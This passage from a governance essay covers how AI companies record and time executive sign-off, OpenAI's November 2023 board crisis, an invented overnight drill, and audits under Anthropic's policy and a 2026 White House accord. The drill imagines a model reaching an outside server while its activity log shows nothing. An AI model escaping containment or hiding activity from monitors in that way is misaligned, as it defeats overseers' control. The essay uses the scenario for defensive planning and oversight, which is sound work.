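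The record can be a single paragraph, written before the call ends, that states what the approvers decided, the two or three facts that persuaded them, and who disagreed and why. Full minutes are more detailed but take days, and by then people remember their reasons as better than they were. Named dissent carries more weight than anonymous dissent, though it takes more courage. Lawyers may object to recording either kind because records can end up in court, but a company with no record will struggle to show that its directors were paying attention.

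A review date makes it easier to decide on incomplete evidence. The company can either schedule a review and let the decision stand until then, or make the decision expire unless someone renews it. Expiry suits permissions, such as approval to run a risky test, because forgetting to renew one leaves the company safer. It is a bad choice for a pause, which could end because someone forgot to renew it. A pause should continue until approvers lift it, with a review after a day and then perhaps every three days.

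### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 four directors of OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. The board then had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He waited until departures had left a majority who were not obviously friendly with Altman. He then sent the three independent directors, at their request, a 52-page memo of screenshots and allegations.

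*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to 16 November. According to Fortune (2023), the board announced the next day that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Over the weekend the directors replaced Murati and, according to Sutskever's testimony, discussed a merger with Anthropic. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, prepared to hire Altman and any staff who left.

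More than 700 of about 770 employees told the board in a signed letter that its process had "jeopardized all of this work". Murati's name came first, according to The Verge Today (2026). CBS News reported that Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

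The directors' main reason for firing Altman was that they no longer believed him. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In 2024 she had said that he always had an innocent-sounding explanation (Fortune, 2024). Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). One complaint concerned sign-off. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

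Altman denies trying to deceive the board and speaks of misunderstandings. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their powers but that his conduct did not require his removal. It criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. It also concluded that worries about product safety had not driven the decision to remove him. A committee of the board that replaced these directors released only a summary of the review.

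Sutskever's own testimony is harder to discount. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Much of his memo repeated what Murati had told him, and he had not checked it with the other people it named. One allegation concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the safety board. Two years later he still did not know whether it had gone through, though a few phone calls might have settled the question.

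The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear". A warning to Microsoft might have reached Altman within the hour. But because of the secrecy, the directors learned how others would react only after they had announced the decision. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, whom the board needed most, would not remain interim chief executive unless the directors could justify their decision, according to Toner's testimony. McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

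The directors were also unprepared for legal pressure. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer told Toner the firing might cause the company to collapse and that she would breach her duties unless she resigned at once. She answered that even the company's destruction might fit its mission. Directors who expect to overrule their executives should have their own lawyer and know to whom they owe their duties before they vote.

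Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). In court, he pointed out that the board did fire him, then rehired him and appointed its successors.

A board that ordered a long pause against the wishes of its executives could face the same revolt, since employees and investors would again have a lot of money at stake. Stopping the computers would take less than a minute, but keeping them off for a month would require people with access to the machines who accept the order, and the board should know who they are before it votes. It should also have its reasons ready to publish the same day, because otherwise employees will hear about the decision from its opponents.

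## Rehearsing and auditing the arrangement

OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman before they learned that their interim chief executive would not back them. A company can discover gaps like this with less disruption by rehearsing. A technical drill tests whether an alert goes off and a run stops. A sign-off drill also tests whether people know who can decide, can reach that person at night, and will act when a colleague objects.

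### A drill at two in the morning

Suppose a company plans to launch a model at 10 am. At 2.10 am, the organisers of an unannounced drill send the on-call engineer an alert that a related model has reached an outside server during a test. The network monitor shows traffic leaving the company, but the model's activity log shows none. The safety officer has secretly agreed not to answer the phone. Someone playing the launch manager calls to insist that the alert is false and that stopping now will wreck the launch.

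The organisers use dummy runs that staff can actually stop, and orders about the launch go only to the organisers. One executive who is not taking part knows about the drill and can end it if a real incident begins. The organisers should write down the right answers beforehand, or they will be tempted to excuse whatever happens. In this drill, the engineer should stop the run, because a disagreement between two records does not prove that the alarm is false.

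An invented log of the night might read as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The alert reaches the on-call engineer |
| 02:14 | The engineer acknowledges it |
| 02:22 | The "launch manager" asks the engineer to wait until morning |
| 02:31 | The engineer orders a halt |
| 02:33 | The run has stopped |
| 02:40 | The engineer asks the safety officer to pause all runs of the model and postpone the launch |
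| 03:25 | The engineer gives up on the safety officer and calls the deputy |
| 03:32 | The deputy answers |
| 03:50 | The deputy orders the pause and messages the chief executive about the launch |
| 04:35 | The last run has paused |
| 07:05 | The chief executive opens the message |
| 08:10 | The chief executive postpones the launch |

The halt went well. The engineer ordered it 21 minutes after the alert, despite the phone call, and it took two minutes to carry out.

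The pause took 70 minutes to approve, and the engineer spent 45 of them trying to reach someone who was unavailable. If the rule had been to call the deputy after ten minutes, the pause would have come 35 minutes sooner. More analysts would not have saved any of that time. Stopping the runs then took another 45 minutes, so the company should also find out why it could not stop them faster.

The launch decision took five and a half hours, the longest delay in the log, but it did the least harm. Nothing was due to go out until 10 am, so the deputy could reasonably let the chief executive sleep. The same delay would have been a serious failure if the launch had been set to go ahead by default, because stopping it would have depended on one person reading a message in time.

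A single drill is weak evidence that approvers can be reached. If the deputy is out of reach one night in five, one drill has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem, and four drills still have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴). Phone tests are an easy way to gather more evidence. Calling six approvers and deputies once a month, at random hours, gives 72 results a year, so the organisation can measure how easy they are to reach instead of guessing. Some drills should also use alerts that staff can prove false, because otherwise people learn that the right answer in a drill is always to stop.

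### What exercises in other fields have found

American nuclear plants come closest to measuring decision delay routinely. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, a plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing signs of one, and must then notify state and local authorities within another 15. Plants report how often staff completed these steps correctly and on time over the previous two years, counting both drills and real events. A score below 90 per cent brings extra scrutiny from the regulator, and plants nearly always score higher.

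A plant's shift manager can declare an emergency without asking an executive, which supports delegating such decisions. But crews usually know when a drill is coming, plants score much of their own performance, and the scenarios match written tables of warning signs. Staff at an AI company may face a kind of incident that no such table covers.

In May 2000, the US government ran TOPOFF, an exercise that simulated the release of plague in Denver. *A Plague on Your City*, published the following year by Thomas Inglesby and two colleagues, reports that officials made many decisions on conference calls with 50 to 100 people. Participants said this was inefficient and delayed action. The evidence comes from observations and interviews from one exercise, and no smaller group faced the same scenario for comparison.

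Waking Shark II, a Bank of England exercise held in November 2013, tested the response of about 220 people from banks, market operators and public authorities to a simulated cyberattack. Its report recommended a single body to coordinate communication across the industry and reminded firms to report major incidents to their regulators. The exercise compressed a three-day scenario into one day and gathered the participants in one place, so it could not measure how long they would take to reach one another at night.

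A drill that went wrong in Hawaii left a better record of delay. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message included "this is not a drill", and at 8.07 am an officer sent a real warning to phones across the state. The governor knew by 8.09 that it was false but did not post a correction on Twitter until 8.24, partly because he had forgotten his login details. The correction reached phones at 8.45. The state agency had no message ready for a false alarm, and staff first consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose approval they thought they needed, though it later said they did not.

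In Hawaii the people with authority were awake and had known the facts for more than half an hour. They lost time because they sought an approval they didn't need and had no message written in advance. A single accident cannot show how common such delays are, but both faults are easy to look for in a drill. The accident is also a good reason to keep drills off live systems.

AI exercises have so far focused on topics other than executive sign-off. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry for a four-hour discussion of a hypothetical AI security incident. The discussion was mainly about how companies and agencies would share information, not how quickly an executive would approve a shutdown.

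OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put one team in charge of "safety drills". The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan under which the company may hold a retrospective "if needed". OpenAI would learn more by reviewing every serious alert, including those that came to nothing, since staff who dismissed an alert are unlikely to think it needs a review.

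### Measures to keep between drills

Drills test rare events, while ordinary records show whether the arrangement is wearing out. Someone who is not an approver should keep these figures.

| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Median decision delay | Approvers are generally slow | It looks healthy even if a few urgent requests wait for days |
| Slowest decision delay | Nobody covers nights, weekends or holidays | Requests still open are missing unless someone adds them |
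| Utilisation of each approver | One person is overloaded | An approver who skims files looks less busy |
| Share of requests settled below executive level | Executives still make decisions they have handed down | It also rises if staff stop passing on serious matters |
| Share of triggers acted on | Staff ignore the rules | A trigger that never fires does not count against it |
| Overrides, and who made them | A threshold is wrong, or a team is under pressure | A low number may mean that nobody logs them |
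| Halts later judged mistaken | If there are many, the monitor is poor. If there are almost none, staff wait for certainty | The run's owner may be the one judging |

The company needs both the median and the longest decision delay. Suppose nine requests for a pause took between 10 and 45 minutes, with a median of 25, and a tenth took nine hours. The tenth barely changes the median, but it may have been the request that mattered. A request that has waited three weeks without an answer has no decision delay yet, so the company should list it with its current age.

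Staff can fail to act on most triggers even when they have clear rules and training, as happened in the MERIT hospital trial. If there are only a few triggers a year, the company should review each case instead of relying on the percentage acted on.

None of these figures reliably reveals approval without reading, but the time at which an approver opened the file can. Someone who opened a 40-page file at 16:02 and approved it at 16:06 clearly did not read it all. An approver can pass this check without reading the file by leaving it open all afternoon, so drills should sometimes include a file with a planted error, such as a summary that contradicts the test results. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

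Decisions made outside the approval process, like Microsoft's 2022 test in India, leave no request whose handling time can be measured, so the company should regularly repeat its search for launches that lack a matching approval. It should also look into any sudden fall in requests, which may mean that delegation is working or that staff have stopped asking for approval.

### What an outsider can check

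Outsiders see almost none of these figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the clause does not commit Anthropic to publishing it.

Such a review could check whether the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer both approved a risk report and whether at least 200 employees received it. The policy sets no time limit for approval, so taking three weeks would not be a violation. The review could also find full compliance even if both officers had signed the report without reading it.

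Anthropic's separate outside review of its risk reports does examine the reasoning. If an outside expert quickly finds an obvious error in a report that two approvers accepted, the approvers probably did not read it closely. However, Anthropic commits to this review only when its independent Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

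More companies will soon have auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here covers AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

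In December the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns, agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies said only that they "will aim" for the board committee to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders will therefore be able to check on 1 January that a company has an auditor, but probably not what the auditor has found.

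The scope of the audit matters more than its date. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord calls for auditors to assess whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could reasonably take that to include whether staff act on alerts. An executive's approval is less naturally seen as a control, and a company that doesn't want auditors to measure how long its executives take to approve decisions can leave that out of the contract.

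Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who can audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could agree to a narrow scope or assess controls it helped design. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

| Measure | Anthropic's compliance review | Audits under the accord |
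|---|---|---|
| Median and slowest decision delay | No | Only if sign-off counts as a control |
| Utilisation of each approver | No | No |
| Share settled below executive level | No | Unlikely |
| Share of triggers acted on | Unlikely | Probably, for automated alerts |
| Overrides | Only those that break the policy | Probably, if staff log them |
| Halts later judged mistaken | No | Possibly, as a test of the monitoring |
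| Approval without reading | No | Unlikely |
| Decisions outside the process | Yes, if reviewers start from actual releases | Yes, if auditors can see the server logs |

The internal teams could measure everything in the table, but the accord does not require them to publish anything. They may also report to the executives whose delays they would be timing, so they need direct access to the board committee.

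If OpenAI follows its September guidelines on safety documents for training runs, an auditor could check whether approval is a real condition for continuing a run, without timing anyone. The auditor would compare the date on each document with the computer's record of the run. If a run continued before anyone approved its document, approval was not a real condition.

Regulators, investors and journalists can ask each company whether its auditor's contract covers sign-off, whether the auditor or the company picks the cases, and whether the auditor can call an unannounced drill. A company can answer all three without revealing anything about its models.
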